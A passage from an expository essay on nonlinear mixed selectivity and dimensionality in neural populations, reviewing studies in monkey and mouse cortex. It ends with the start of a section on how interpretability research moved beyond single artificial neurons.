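where t is its threshold. There are four conditions, and the readout can fire or stay silent in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. With the right weights and threshold it can produce 14 of the 16.

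| Conditions in which the readout should fire | Number of labelings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All or none | 2 | 0 > −0.5 (always fires) |
| Just one | 4 | x + y > 1.5 (two strawberries) |
| All but one | 4 | x + y > 0.5 (all but two bananas) |
| Both with the same fruit, or both with the same smell | 4 | x > 0.5 (strawberry fruit) |
| Both mismatches, or both matches | 2 | Impossible |

Firing only for mismatches is the exclusive-or problem, in which one variable or the other must be 1, but not both. To fire for each mismatch, the readout needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t. To stay silent for two bananas, when both variables are 0, it needs t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > t, and the readout also fires for two strawberries. To decide when to eat, the mouse needs a readout that fires only for matches, and the same argument with the signs reversed rules that out too.

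Adding a linear mixed neuron does not help. If a third neuron's activity is x + y and its weight is w₃, the total is

w₁x + w₂y + w₃(x + y) = (w₁ + w₃)x + (w₂ + w₃)y

which is a weighted sum of x and y again. The readout could already compute this sum from the two pure neurons.

If the third neuron's activity is xy instead, it is active only for two strawberries, and both missing labelings become possible:

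Mismatch: x + y − 2xy > 0.5

Match: −x − y + 2xy > −0.5

The sums for the four conditions, in the order of the earlier table, are 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the first line and 0, −1, −1 and 0 in the second. The other 14 labelings need no weight on the third neuron, so all 16 are now available.

In the activity space of two pure neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and a linear readout divides the square with a straight line. The two matches are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two conditions. The linear mixed neuron adds a third axis, but the four points still lie on a single, tilted plane. The multiplying neuron lifts one corner off the plane, turning the square into a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any of its corners from the rest, including the two matches. This raises the dimensionality of the four responses, the number of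 axes needed to locate them, from two to three.

With pure neurons, the share of labelings that a linear readout can produce shrinks quickly as variables are added. It can produce 14 of 16 labelings with two on/off variables, 104 of 256 with three, and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 per cent, with four.

### Where the idea came from

A neuron can multiply two binary inputs by adding them and applying a threshold. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a neuron that fires only when their sum passes 1.5 computes xy. Artificial units have always worked in much this way, so units that mix their inputs are almost unavoidable. According to Tye and colleagues, Frank Rosenblatt was probably the first to see how useful they are. His perceptron, an early artificial neural network, had a middle layer with random connections to the inputs. The resulting mixtures let a linear readout separate patterns that it could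 not separate in the raw input.

Psychologists who studied networks in the 1980s reached a similar idea, conjunctive coding, through the binding problem. If separate neurons represent red, blue, square and triangle, then a red square next to a blue triangle activates the same four neurons as a blue square next to a red triangle. If some neurons instead represent combinations, such as "red and square", the two scenes activate different neurons.

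Support vector machines, a standard method in machine learning, get the same benefit without building the additional units. They compare pairs of inputs with a function called a kernel. For two inputs (x, y) and (x′, y′), one common kernel is

(1 + xx′ + yy′)²

Multiplying this out gives, among other terms, 2(xy)(x′y′). The machine therefore compares the inputs as if each had an extra coordinate proportional to xy, although it never calculates that coordinate separately.

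Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues applied this reasoning to the prefrontal cortex in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (2010). They modelled networks whose neurons feed back to one another and carry out tasks with changing rules, and argued that such networks need neurons with diverse responses. Tye and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2010 paper, regard it as the first to clearly link nonlinear mixing with higher dimensionality.

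The neurons must differ from one another, because a thousand copies of the neuron xy add only one axis, the same as a single copy. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, therefore warn that we cannot infer a population's dimensionality from the properties of individual neurons. Random connections easily produce diversity, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that simple models with fixed random connections only partly explain the mixing in prefrontal recordings.

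### Twenty-four conditions in the prefrontal cortex

In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues including Melissa Warden and Earl Miller looked for high dimensionality in recordings that Warden and Miller had made from two monkeys. In each trial a monkey saw two objects, separated by a short delay, and had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. In the recognition task it then saw another sequence and let go of a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Any of four objects could come first and any of the other three second, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

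Many of the 237 neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D, but only when they came second, after object C, in the recall task. An experimenter who varied one thing at a time would probably have missed what drove that neuron.

Rigotti and colleagues first tested how much information the neurons carried beyond their ordinary tuning. A neuron is classically selective for the task if its average firing rate over the 12 recall conditions differs from its average over the 12 recognition conditions. They added noise to each neuron's responses that made these two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder to identify the task from the whole population's responses. Its accuracy was no better than chance at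 the start of the trial, but rose well above chance as the monkey saw more objects, and rose further when the decoder had more neurons. The results were similar when they decoded the identity of the first and second objects.

The mouse example shows how this is possible. Suppose neuron M fires when the fruit matches the smell, and neuron B fires when the smell is strawberry. On average, each fires equally often for both fruits. But a readout that fires only when both neurons are active identifies the fruit correctly in three of the four conditions, missing only the strawberry after a banana smell. It cannot be right in all four, because M and B each have the same average activity for both fruits, which makes the readout's average score the same for both. With more conditions, the unavoidable mistakes can make up a smaller share of the total.

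Next they estimated the population's dimensionality. Noise makes this hard to measure directly, since random scatter pushes points off any plane. Instead, they estimated how many labelings of the conditions a linear readout could reliably produce, training it on some trials and testing it on others. If the number is M, the dimensionality is approximately

d = log₂ M

With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ labelings (about 16.8 million), so d can be at most 24. Twenty-four points need at most 23 axes, but the readout's adjustable threshold acts as one more. The formula is exact at this maximum and only approximate below it.

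During the second delay, when the monkeys held both objects in memory, the estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum of 24. Simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise gave fewer than eight dimensions, no matter how many neurons were simulated. This matches a count by hand, which gives seven axes, with three to place the four possible first objects, three to place the second objects and one to place the task. By the formula, eight dimensions correspond to 256 labelings, compared with 16.8 million for 24 dimensions.

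Two features of the method affect how much we can conclude from the figure. Rigotti and colleagues combined recordings of the 237 neurons from different sessions as if they had all been recorded at once. To see what a larger population could do, they also created new neurons by relabelling the objects in the data from real ones, for instance by treating a neuron's response to A as its response to B. They checked that this did not create artificial dimensions, but the result for large populations is still an extrapolation from 237 neurons.

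A code with a separate neuron for each condition would also have scored 24, because a readout could produce any labeling by giving a positive weight to the neurons for the conditions to be labeled positive. The neuron xy in the mouse example is of this kind, because it fires in only one condition. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats a grandmother cell for a combination of features as one form of nonlinear mixed selectivity. So high dimensionality alone does not show that a code is distributed.

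Rigotti and colleagues ruled out this possibility with two findings. A typical condition activated many neurons, whereas a code of dedicated cells would activate only a small share. The neurons with the sparsest responses, which most resembled dedicated cells, also contributed little to the high dimensionality. Most of it came from neurons that responded in many conditions, each in a different pattern.

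### When the monkeys made mistakes

If high dimensionality helps an animal to choose correctly, it should be lower when the animal chooses wrongly. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, because the recognition task had too few errors. They used the 121 neurons with enough error trials. On correct trials the dimensionality was close to its maximum, which was now 12 because only one task was involved. On error trials it was much lower. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop.

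The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, since a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials. When Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, the gap in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained. When they subtracted the nonlinear part, it almost vanished. They suggested that the information was still there, but no longer in a form that let downstream neurons produce the right response. Since they only recorded activity, something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the errors and the drop in dimensionality.

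Later work from Christos Constantinidis's laboratory did not find the same link. In *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020) compared recordings from six monkeys before training with recordings from monkeys that had learned to report whether a second stimulus matched the first. Before training, the animals only had to keep their eyes on a spot while stimuli appeared. In one task the trained monkeys compared locations, in another shapes, and in a third both. For each neuron, they tested for an interaction between the location or shape of the second stimulus and whether it matched the first. The table gives their results for the period when the second stimulus was on screen.

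| Task | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Nonlinear mixed neurons | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Location | Dimensionality | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Shape | Nonlinear mixed neurons | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Shape | Dimensionality | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Training therefore increased nonlinear mixing for location but not significantly for shape. Making the task more complex did not increase nonlinear mixing. The share of nonlinear neurons was 4.1 per cent when the monkeys had to remember only the shape and 4.4 per cent when they had to remember both shape and location. The average interaction was also no weaker on error trials.

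In a second study, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested two other monkeys on a location task and found nonlinear mixing in 8.7 per cent of 404 prefrontal neurons. The mixing became stronger within a session as the monkeys learned where stimuli were likely to appear, which fits the idea that it supports flexible behaviour. But again it did not differ between correct and error trials.

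These comparisons were not very sensitive. In the shape and combined tasks, about 5 per cent of neurons passed the test, which is as many as would pass by chance given its 5 per cent false positive rate. In the second study, the average score for the interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors, and a score of about 1 is expected when there is no interaction. There was hardly any nonlinear mixing on correct trials, so it had little room to fall on error trials. Both papers acknowledge this problem, as well as the small number of error trials.

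*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* supports Rigotti and colleagues with an experiment on mice. The mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one by an exclusive-or rule to know which way to turn. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex. This experiment tests the idea more directly than the monkey studies do, because the mice could not solve the task without combining the cues.

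The monkey results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different variables. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues treated "match" as a single variable, but a match is a nonlinear combination of two stimuli, like the match between fruit and smell. A neuron that fired for every match, wherever it appeared, would count as pure in their analysis. It would count as nonlinear if they had described each trial by its first and second locations, which is closer to how Rigotti and colleagues described theirs. Their analysis may therefore have classified some of the mixing that the task required as pure selectivity. Kaufman and colleagues point out that dimensionality does not depend on how the experimenter names the variables.

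The groups also measured different things on error trials. The Constantinidis laboratory averaged the strength of the interaction across single neurons, whereas Rigotti and colleagues measured what a readout of the whole population could do. Many interactions too weak to pass a significance test can still raise the population's dimensionality if they differ from neuron to neuron.

The tasks differed too. Tye and colleagues explain that a network trained for one task may need only a few nonlinear neurons of the right kind, even if the task is complex. High dimensionality is most useful when the animal may have to do many things with the same information. The monkeys in the 2013 analysis switched between two tasks with the same objects. Recordings from monkeys that learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch fit this explanation. Their prefrontal activity was high-dimensional and randomly mixed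 at first, then became low-dimensional and specific to the rule as the monkeys learned it.

The 2013 result is good evidence that prefrontal activity can be high-dimensional and that its dimensionality can fall when a monkey makes a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that complex tasks generally require widespread nonlinear mixing. A stronger test would be to disrupt this mixing while leaving each neuron's average tuning intact, and see whether the animal makes more mistakes.

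### Fewer errors from the same spikes

Besides allowing flexible readout, nonlinear mixing can protect information against noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) showed mathematically in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. Suppose each stimulus has K features, such as shape and colour, and each feature has n possible values. In their code of order O, every neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. A code of order 1 is pure, with separate neurons for "red" and "square". In a code of order 2, one neuron responds to red squares and another to blue squares.

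Noise causes an error when it moves the population's response closer to the point for another stimulus than to the right one. The distance between the two most similar stimuli is therefore a good guide to reliability. The comparison is only fair if the codes use the same energy, which Johnston and colleagues define as the sum of the squared firing rates. They found that

(smallest distance)² / energy = 2O / K

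The more features each neuron combines, the further apart the responses are for the same energy.

For example, with two features, a red square activates two neurons in the pure code, "red" and "square". If the colour changes to blue, the "blue" neuron replaces the "red" one but the "square" neuron stays active, so half of the energy doesn't help distinguish the two stimuli. In the code of order 2, the red square activates one neuron and the blue square activates a different one, so all the energy helps distinguish them.

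The error rate falls quickly as the distance grows, so mixing can reduce errors greatly. With three features of five values each and fairly weak noise, Johnston and colleagues' approximate formula gives about one error in 700 for the pure code and one in 80 million for the fully mixed code. The benefit remains if the spikes are spread over many neurons instead of coming from one neuron per stimulus, because rotating the activity space does not change any distances.

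But mixing needs more neurons. In the same example, the pure code uses 15 neurons and the fully mixed code uses 125. With six features of ten values each, the pure code uses 60 and the fully mixed code one million. Neurons use energy even when they are silent, so the best amount of mixing depends on how much energy is available. When Johnston and colleagues took this energy use into account, some mixing was still better than none over a wide range of values, including their rough estimates for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

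Mixing also changes which errors are likely. In a pure code, the most likely error is to get one feature wrong, but a fully mixed code puts all stimuli equally far apart, so any stimulus can be mistaken for any other. The size of the error matters little if the alternatives are a hat, a sock and a glove, but mistaking an angle of 90 degrees for 100 is much better than mistaking it for 180. When Johnston and colleagues measured the size of errors as well as their number, less mixed codes did better at low energy.

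This seems to contradict Rigotti and colleagues, who described nonlinear mixing as the most useful form of selectivity but also the most fragile, but they were concerned with a different source of noise. Johnston and colleagues mostly assumed that noise enters after the neurons have mixed their inputs, when the larger distances help. Rigotti and colleagues were thinking of irrelevant signals that enter the mixture and change the result unpredictably. Johnston and colleagues also tested noise in the inputs and found that some kinds led to more errors in the more mixed codes. So whether mixing makes a code more reliable depends partly on where the noise comes from.

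### The price of high dimensionality

An animal often has to apply what it has learned to a new situation, and a code that separates every condition from every other can make this harder. Suppose a readout learns to fire for strawberries, but during training they always come after a banana smell. With two pure neurons, it learns the rule x > 0.5, which also works after a strawberry smell. If each of the four conditions has its own neuron instead, the readout learns a positive weight for the "strawberry after a banana smell" neuron. That neuron is silent after a strawberry smell, so this weight doesn't help there. The second code allows all 16 labelings, but the mouse would have to learn about each condition separately.

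Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used essentially this test on recordings from monkeys. They trained decoders on some of a task's conditions and tested them on others. If a decoder for a variable still worked, they called the representation of that variable abstract. Abstraction usually goes with low dimensionality, because it ignores the differences between situations that share a feature. But the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex both represented several variables abstractly while remaining high-dimensional, as did simulated neural networks.

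A small change to the mouse example shows that this is possible. Keep the two pure neurons, x and y, and add a weak nonlinear neuron with activity z = xy/2. All 16 labelings are still available, because the readout can double its weight on z. For mismatches, the rule becomes

x + y − 4z > 0.5

A readout that learns to detect strawberries after a banana smell can use the rule x > 0.5, which also works after a strawberry smell. If it learns after a strawberry smell instead, a natural rule is x + z/2 > 0.625, where the threshold is halfway between the scores for the two fruits. This rule also works after a banana smell. The four points now form a nearly flat square, which allows generalisation, but its slight bend still lets a readout compute the exclusive-or. However, a readout that detects mismatches is more vulnerable to noise because it relies on a weak signal.

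The brain may also use different formats at different stages. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Their prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers, and a decoder trained on some pairs could read the decision for others. Judging whether two numbers match is another problem that a linear readout cannot solve from pure neurons, so some nonlinear mixing had to come before the abstract decision.

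Even an animal that never had to generalise could not mix all variables at once. Twenty on/off variables produce about a million conditions (2²⁰), and a population needs roughly as many suitably diverse neurons to give each condition its own dimension. Tye and colleagues point out that the brain needs far fewer neurons if different tasks involve different variables. If ten of the 20 variables matter in one task and the other ten in another, the two sets need only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons. They also suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals might select which variables are mixed at a given moment.

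## How common are mixed neurons, and where do specialised ones remain?

Neurons that mix variables are common well beyond the prefrontal cortex. In the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, a cell's firing can depend on where an animal is, which way its head points and how fast it runs. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, it can depend on the animal's position as well as the odour. Kaufman and colleagues reviewed these findings and describe mixing as the norm in many brain areas. Yet some entorhinal cells respond to only one of the three variables, and concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe are highly selective. Neuroscientists still disagree about how specialised neurons are and whether they come in distinct functional types.

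### How to test for groups of neurons

A neuron's response profile lists its responses to every condition or, more compactly, how strongly each task variable affects it. Selectivity is categorical if neurons fall into distinct groups with similar profiles, and category-free if their profiles vary without forming groups. To look for groups, researchers plot each neuron as a point, with an axis for each condition or variable, whereas in the usual activation space each neuron is an axis.

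The table shows four imaginary populations of six neurons from the mouse that smells and finds fruit. Each pair of numbers gives the effects of the fruit and the smell, in that order, on one neuron in spikes per second.

| Population | Effects on the six neurons (fruit, smell) | Groups | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 0), (19, 1), (21, −1), (0, 20), (1, 19), (−1, 21) | Two | Hardly any mixing |
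| B | (20, 10), (19, 11), (21, 9), (10, −20), (11, −19), (9, −21) | Two | All |
| C | (20, 0), (10, 17), (−10, 17), (−20, 0), (−10, −17), (10, −17) | None | Most |
| D | (5, 0), (10, 0), (15, 0), (20, 0), (25, 0), (30, 0) | None | None |

Populations A and B are categorical, while C and D are category-free. Neurons in distinct groups can still be mixed, as in B, and neurons that don't form groups can each respond to a single variable, as in D.

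With thousands of neurons and many variables, nobody can judge this by eye. A common measure is the silhouette score. After an algorithm has divided the neurons into groups, each neuron's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other neurons in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. Population A, split into its two groups, has an average score of 0.93. But if we split C and D down the middle, they score 0.25 and 0.51, although neither has any groups. D scores higher because an elongated cloud of points divides easily into two ends.

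A high score therefore means little without a comparison. Posani, Wang and colleagues (*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, 2024) generated artificial populations from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real neurons. These populations are as elongated as the real one but have no groups by design. The real neurons count as categorical if they score much higher than the artificial ones. Another test, ePAIRS, makes a similar comparison using the angles between neurons' profiles.

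Neither outcome of such a test is conclusive. The test can miss real groups if there are too few neurons or too many variables. A significant result rules out a single Gaussian cloud, but the neurons might still form a single cloud of another shape, with no groups.

### A survey of the mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The stimulus appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a block of trials, then more often on the other side in the next block. The 2024 preprint covers 13,733 neurons in 43 regions of the cortex. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026) gives the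 final number as more than 14,000.

Posani and colleagues estimated how eight variables affected each neuron's activity: the stimulus's side and contrast, the block, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. They then tested for groups of neurons only in regions where the model described at least 50 neurons well enough, which left fewer than half of the 43 regions.

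Only three regions had significant groups: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch on the upper limb. Groups tended to be weaker in regions higher in the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive areas (correlation −0.63).

Even in those three regions, the groups did not correspond to single variables. In the primary visual cortex, the block, the stimulus's contrast, the mouse's choice and its whisker movements all helped to define the groups. The analysis also did not test for the kind of specialisation Hubel and Wiesel found, because the angle of a line was not among the eight variables. Cells that prefer different angles might not form groups anyway, since angles vary continuously.

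When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions that had no groups of their own, they found groups across the regions for touch and movement and across those along the middle of the cortex, but not across the prefrontal regions. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole areas lean one way but each contains a mix of opinions.

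Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings, thinks this arrangement makes a brain easier to build. She told The Transmitter, for *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, don't need precise targets in a less structured brain.

Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. The data support this, but only for one task and eight variables. The model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in the average neuron's firing, and the rest was noise or depended on something else. A neuron might belong to a group that only a task with different demands would reveal.

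### High-dimensional and highly separable

The published title calls the representations "highly separable", whereas the preprint's title called them "always high-dimensional". The study used a different measure for each property.

The first is the participation ratio, which measures how evenly a population's responses spread over the available axes. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the perpendicular axes that best fit the points, then

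PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If all the variation lies along one axis, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over n axes, the ratio is n.

The second measure, shattering dimensionality, reflects how many labelings a linear readout can produce, like the one that Rigotti and colleagues used in 2013.

Suppose that one neuron in the mouse fires 10 spikes a second above its average for strawberries and 10 below it for bananas, and a second neuron does the same for the smell. A third fires 1 above its average for a match and 1 below for a mismatch. The variances are 100, 100 and 1, so

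PR = 201² / (100² + 100² + 1²) = 2.02

By this measure the responses are almost flat, but without noise a readout can still produce all 16 labelings, as with the nearly flat square described earlier. If the third neuron's firing also varied by 10, the ratio would rise to 3, but the number of labelings would still be 16.

Posani and colleagues applied both measures to 16 conditions, defined by the stimulus's side and contrast, the block, and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers. The participation ratio was lower in primary sensory regions and rose along the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.75. Shattering dimensionality was above 90 per cent of its maximum in every region. "Highly separable" is more accurate than "high-dimensional" here, because the responses in some regions were high-dimensional by only one of the two measures.

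Regions with stronger groups also tended to have a lower participation ratio (a correlation of −0.75). We should expect this, because a group of identical neurons varies along only one axis, so three such groups need at most three axes. Neurons in real groups aren't identical, and their differences add small amounts of variation along other axes, which may be why sensory regions remained so separable.

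A population without groups can still have low dimensionality. If the neurons in population C simply add up the effects of fruit and smell, their responses to the four conditions lie on a plane.

### Evidence for specialised groups

In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reported distinct types of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region behind the eyes that is involved in judging rewards. The rats had to combine sensory evidence with a bias, because reward size changed between blocks of trials. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the ePAIRS test showed that the neurons' profiles were not randomly spread. The neurons formed stable groups that resembled variables such as confidence, reward size and overall value. Those that sent signals to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, came specifically from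 the value group. This link to anatomy is hard to explain if the groups were only a product of the statistics.

In 2021, Hocker and colleagues also found clear groups of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex. But each group carried information about every variable they examined, including the rats' choices and past rewards, so these neurons were more like population B than population A.

The mouse survey found no significant groups in the one orbitofrontal region it included. The results may not really conflict, because the survey's eight variables included neither reward size nor confidence. However, Benjamin Hayden told The Transmitter that his team had found a diverse population rather than a cluster of value neurons in a task with risky choices.

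The results also depend on which neurons are studied. Liam Paninski, the survey's other senior author, argues that studies reporting specialised cells typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbours with broader responses. Selection criteria can also differ widely, even within one study. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a study of a model network, required a variable to explain at least half the variation in a unit's activity when looking for categorical coding, but only half a per cent when looking for mixed selectivity.

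*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) challenges the survey most directly. In the experiment, mice heard two tones, each high or low, with a one-second delay after each. They had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold back if they did not. They therefore had to remember the first tone during the first delay, but during the second they could just remember whether to lick.

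The recordings covered 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. Each neuron's profile consisted of 16 numbers, one for its response to each of four pairs of tones in each of four periods of the trial. The ePAIRS test showed that the profiles in both areas were not randomly spread, and a further analysis divided the prefrontal neurons into four groups and the parietal ones into three. One prefrontal group mainly distinguished high from low tones as they played, and another distinguished the remembered tones in the first delay and the planned actions in the second delay.

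A readout trained to identify the remembered tone in the first delay could also be used in the second delay to predict whether the mouse was about to lick. Mice performed better when the directions for these two memories were more closely aligned in the prefrontal cortex.

These memory neurons seem specialised for holding information, but they are mixed in that the information can be a tone or an action. A researcher who had recorded them only during the first delay might have called them tone neurons.

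Osako and colleagues also trained an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity. Silencing one group of its units impaired the processing of tones, and silencing another impaired memory. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex* reports a comparable result for decisions about taste. A model network needed units with certain activity patterns to perform well, but many others could be silenced without consequence. Nobody has shown that silencing one of these groups in a mouse has such a specific effect. Osako and colleagues inactivated whole areas, which made the mice worse at the task in nearly every period. Their study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in August 2026, and according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the team now plans to inhibit the specific groups.

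This result is harder to reconcile with the mouse survey, which found no groups in the prefrontal regions it tested. Osako and colleagues kept the periods of the trial separate, whereas Posani and colleagues mostly added up each variable's effect over the trial. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because groups still became weaker along the hierarchy when Posani and colleagues took timing into account. The tasks differ more, since the wheel task does not require a mouse to hold two kinds of information in memory one after the other. It might therefore never separate memory neurons from the rest.

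### Learning a single rule

Specialised neurons may also depend on how long an animal has practised. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Firing uses energy, and the paper shows mathematically that if a population has to make one variable easy to read out while firing as little as possible, its neurons should respond only to that variable. Simulated networks with a high penalty on firing developed such neurons, while networks with no penalty kept neurons that responded to random mixtures of variables.

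To test the idea, they recorded from two macaques, starting with the animals' first session on a new task. A coloured circle appeared, followed by a shape. Blue with a square or green with a diamond meant a reward, and the other two combinations meant none. This is an exclusive-or rule. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. As they learned, they increasingly looked away early when a trial would bring no reward.

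In this first experiment, Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, a linear readout could identify the colour, the shape and whether their combination was rewarded. By the last stage, the colour and shape had become harder to read out, but the combination had not. The width of the shape, which never affected the reward, had also become harder to read out.

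The population's dimensionality fell as well. Two colours, two shapes and two widths make eight conditions, which can be divided into two sets of four in 35 ways. Wójcik and colleagues measured dimensionality as a readout's average accuracy across these divisions. Without noise, a readout from a population that represented only the rewarded combination would make one division perfectly, 16 with 75 per cent accuracy and 18 at chance, for an average of 63 per cent. If the population had a separate axis for every condition, the average would be 100 per cent.

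The real average fell significantly between the first and last stages, though the prefrontal cortex did not reach the theoretical extreme. The share of the variation along the most important axis rose from 47 to 58 per cent, but it would have been 100 per cent if the neurons had represented only the combination.

The combination also predicted the reward, so neurons that seemed to represent the rule might only have represented the expected reward. A second experiment avoided this problem with a new pair of colours that played the same roles as blue and green. Before the shape appeared, the monkeys could not know whether a reward was coming. As they learned, neural activity in this period gradually came to represent a colour's role rather than the colour itself. By the end of learning, a readout trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. The electrodes moved between sessions, so the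 experiments show that the population changed but could not track individual neurons through learning.

In most experiments, monkeys practise for a long time before researchers record from them. Practising a single fixed rule may make their neurons look more specialised than those of an animal new to the task. Other kinds of training might make them look less specialised. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the monkeys in the 2013 analysis had high-dimensional activity partly because they learned their task in stages. In other studies, a feature that is irrelevant in one block matters in the next, which may lead the brain to keep representing it.

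Practice does not always lower dimensionality, though. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues found higher dimensionality in monkeys trained to compare locations than in untrained monkeys, while for shapes the two groups were about the same. Their untrained monkeys had no reason to combine the stimuli, whereas the new study included rewards that depended on the combination from the first stage. Dimensionality might rise when an animal first has a reason to solve a problem and fall once it has mastered it, but no experiment has yet measured dimensionality throughout that process.

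The experiment also shows that whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure can depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. A neuron that responds only to rewarded combinations can count as either, like the mouse neuron that fires when fruit and smell match.

A clustering test would not show which description is better. In the idealised end point of learning, every neuron responds only to the combination, some strongly and some weakly, as in population D. These responses follow a single Gaussian distribution, so the test that Posani and colleagues used would find no groups, even though every neuron is completely specialised.

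### Where each view has support

The evidence for category-free selectivity is strongest in the mouse cortex outside the primary sensory areas, for one visual decision task and a short list of variables. The evidence for distinct groups of neurons is strongest in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, when rewards vary in size, and in the mouse prefrontal and parietal cortex, when the task has separate periods for perceiving and remembering. Researchers could test whether the difference between tasks explains the disagreement by recording the same prefrontal neurons in both the wheel task and the tone task and analysing both recordings in the same way.

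Dimensionality depends at least as much on what the animal is doing. The dimensionality of prefrontal activity can be close to its maximum in monkeys that switch between tasks, and it can fall over weeks of practice with one rule. Motor cortex activity also has more dimensions across a wide range of movements than during the simple reaches that many earlier studies used, according to an article on dimensionality in The Transmitter.

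None of these recordings tests whether concept cells are exceptional, because they come from other species and mostly from other parts of the brain. Fusi's group is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology to find out whether the results from mice also hold in people.

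## Why did interpretability researchers stop reading single artificial neurons?

By 2017, researchers had found an artificial neuron that tracked whether a reviewer liked a product, and others that responded to table lamps or bicycle wheels. By 2023, many researchers no longer treated the neuron as their basic unit, because too many neurons responded to several unrelated things. They had also found that labelling neurons by the inputs that excite them most, a common method, made the neurons look simpler than they were.

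### Neurons that looked meaningful

Much of the early work borrowed its methods from neuroscience. For example, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested units of AlexNet, an image classifier, with 362 shapes from an earlier study of neurons in the visual cortex.

With an artificial network, researchers could also construct the input that a neuron responds to most. This method, activation maximisation, dates from 2009 and usually starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times until, say, a wheel or a dog's head appears. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) points out that the method assumes the final image shows what kind of information the neuron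 encodes.

The best-known meaningful neuron came from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labelling the reviews as positive or negative. When they trained a linear readout to separate positive from negative reviews, it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a readout of all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network wrote positive reviews when the value was 1, and negative reviews with an occasional positive sentence when it was −1.

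This was good evidence, because it covered a whole test set and showed that the unit affected the output. But the network's training and these tests both used only reviews, so the tests could not show what the unit might respond to in other kinds of text.

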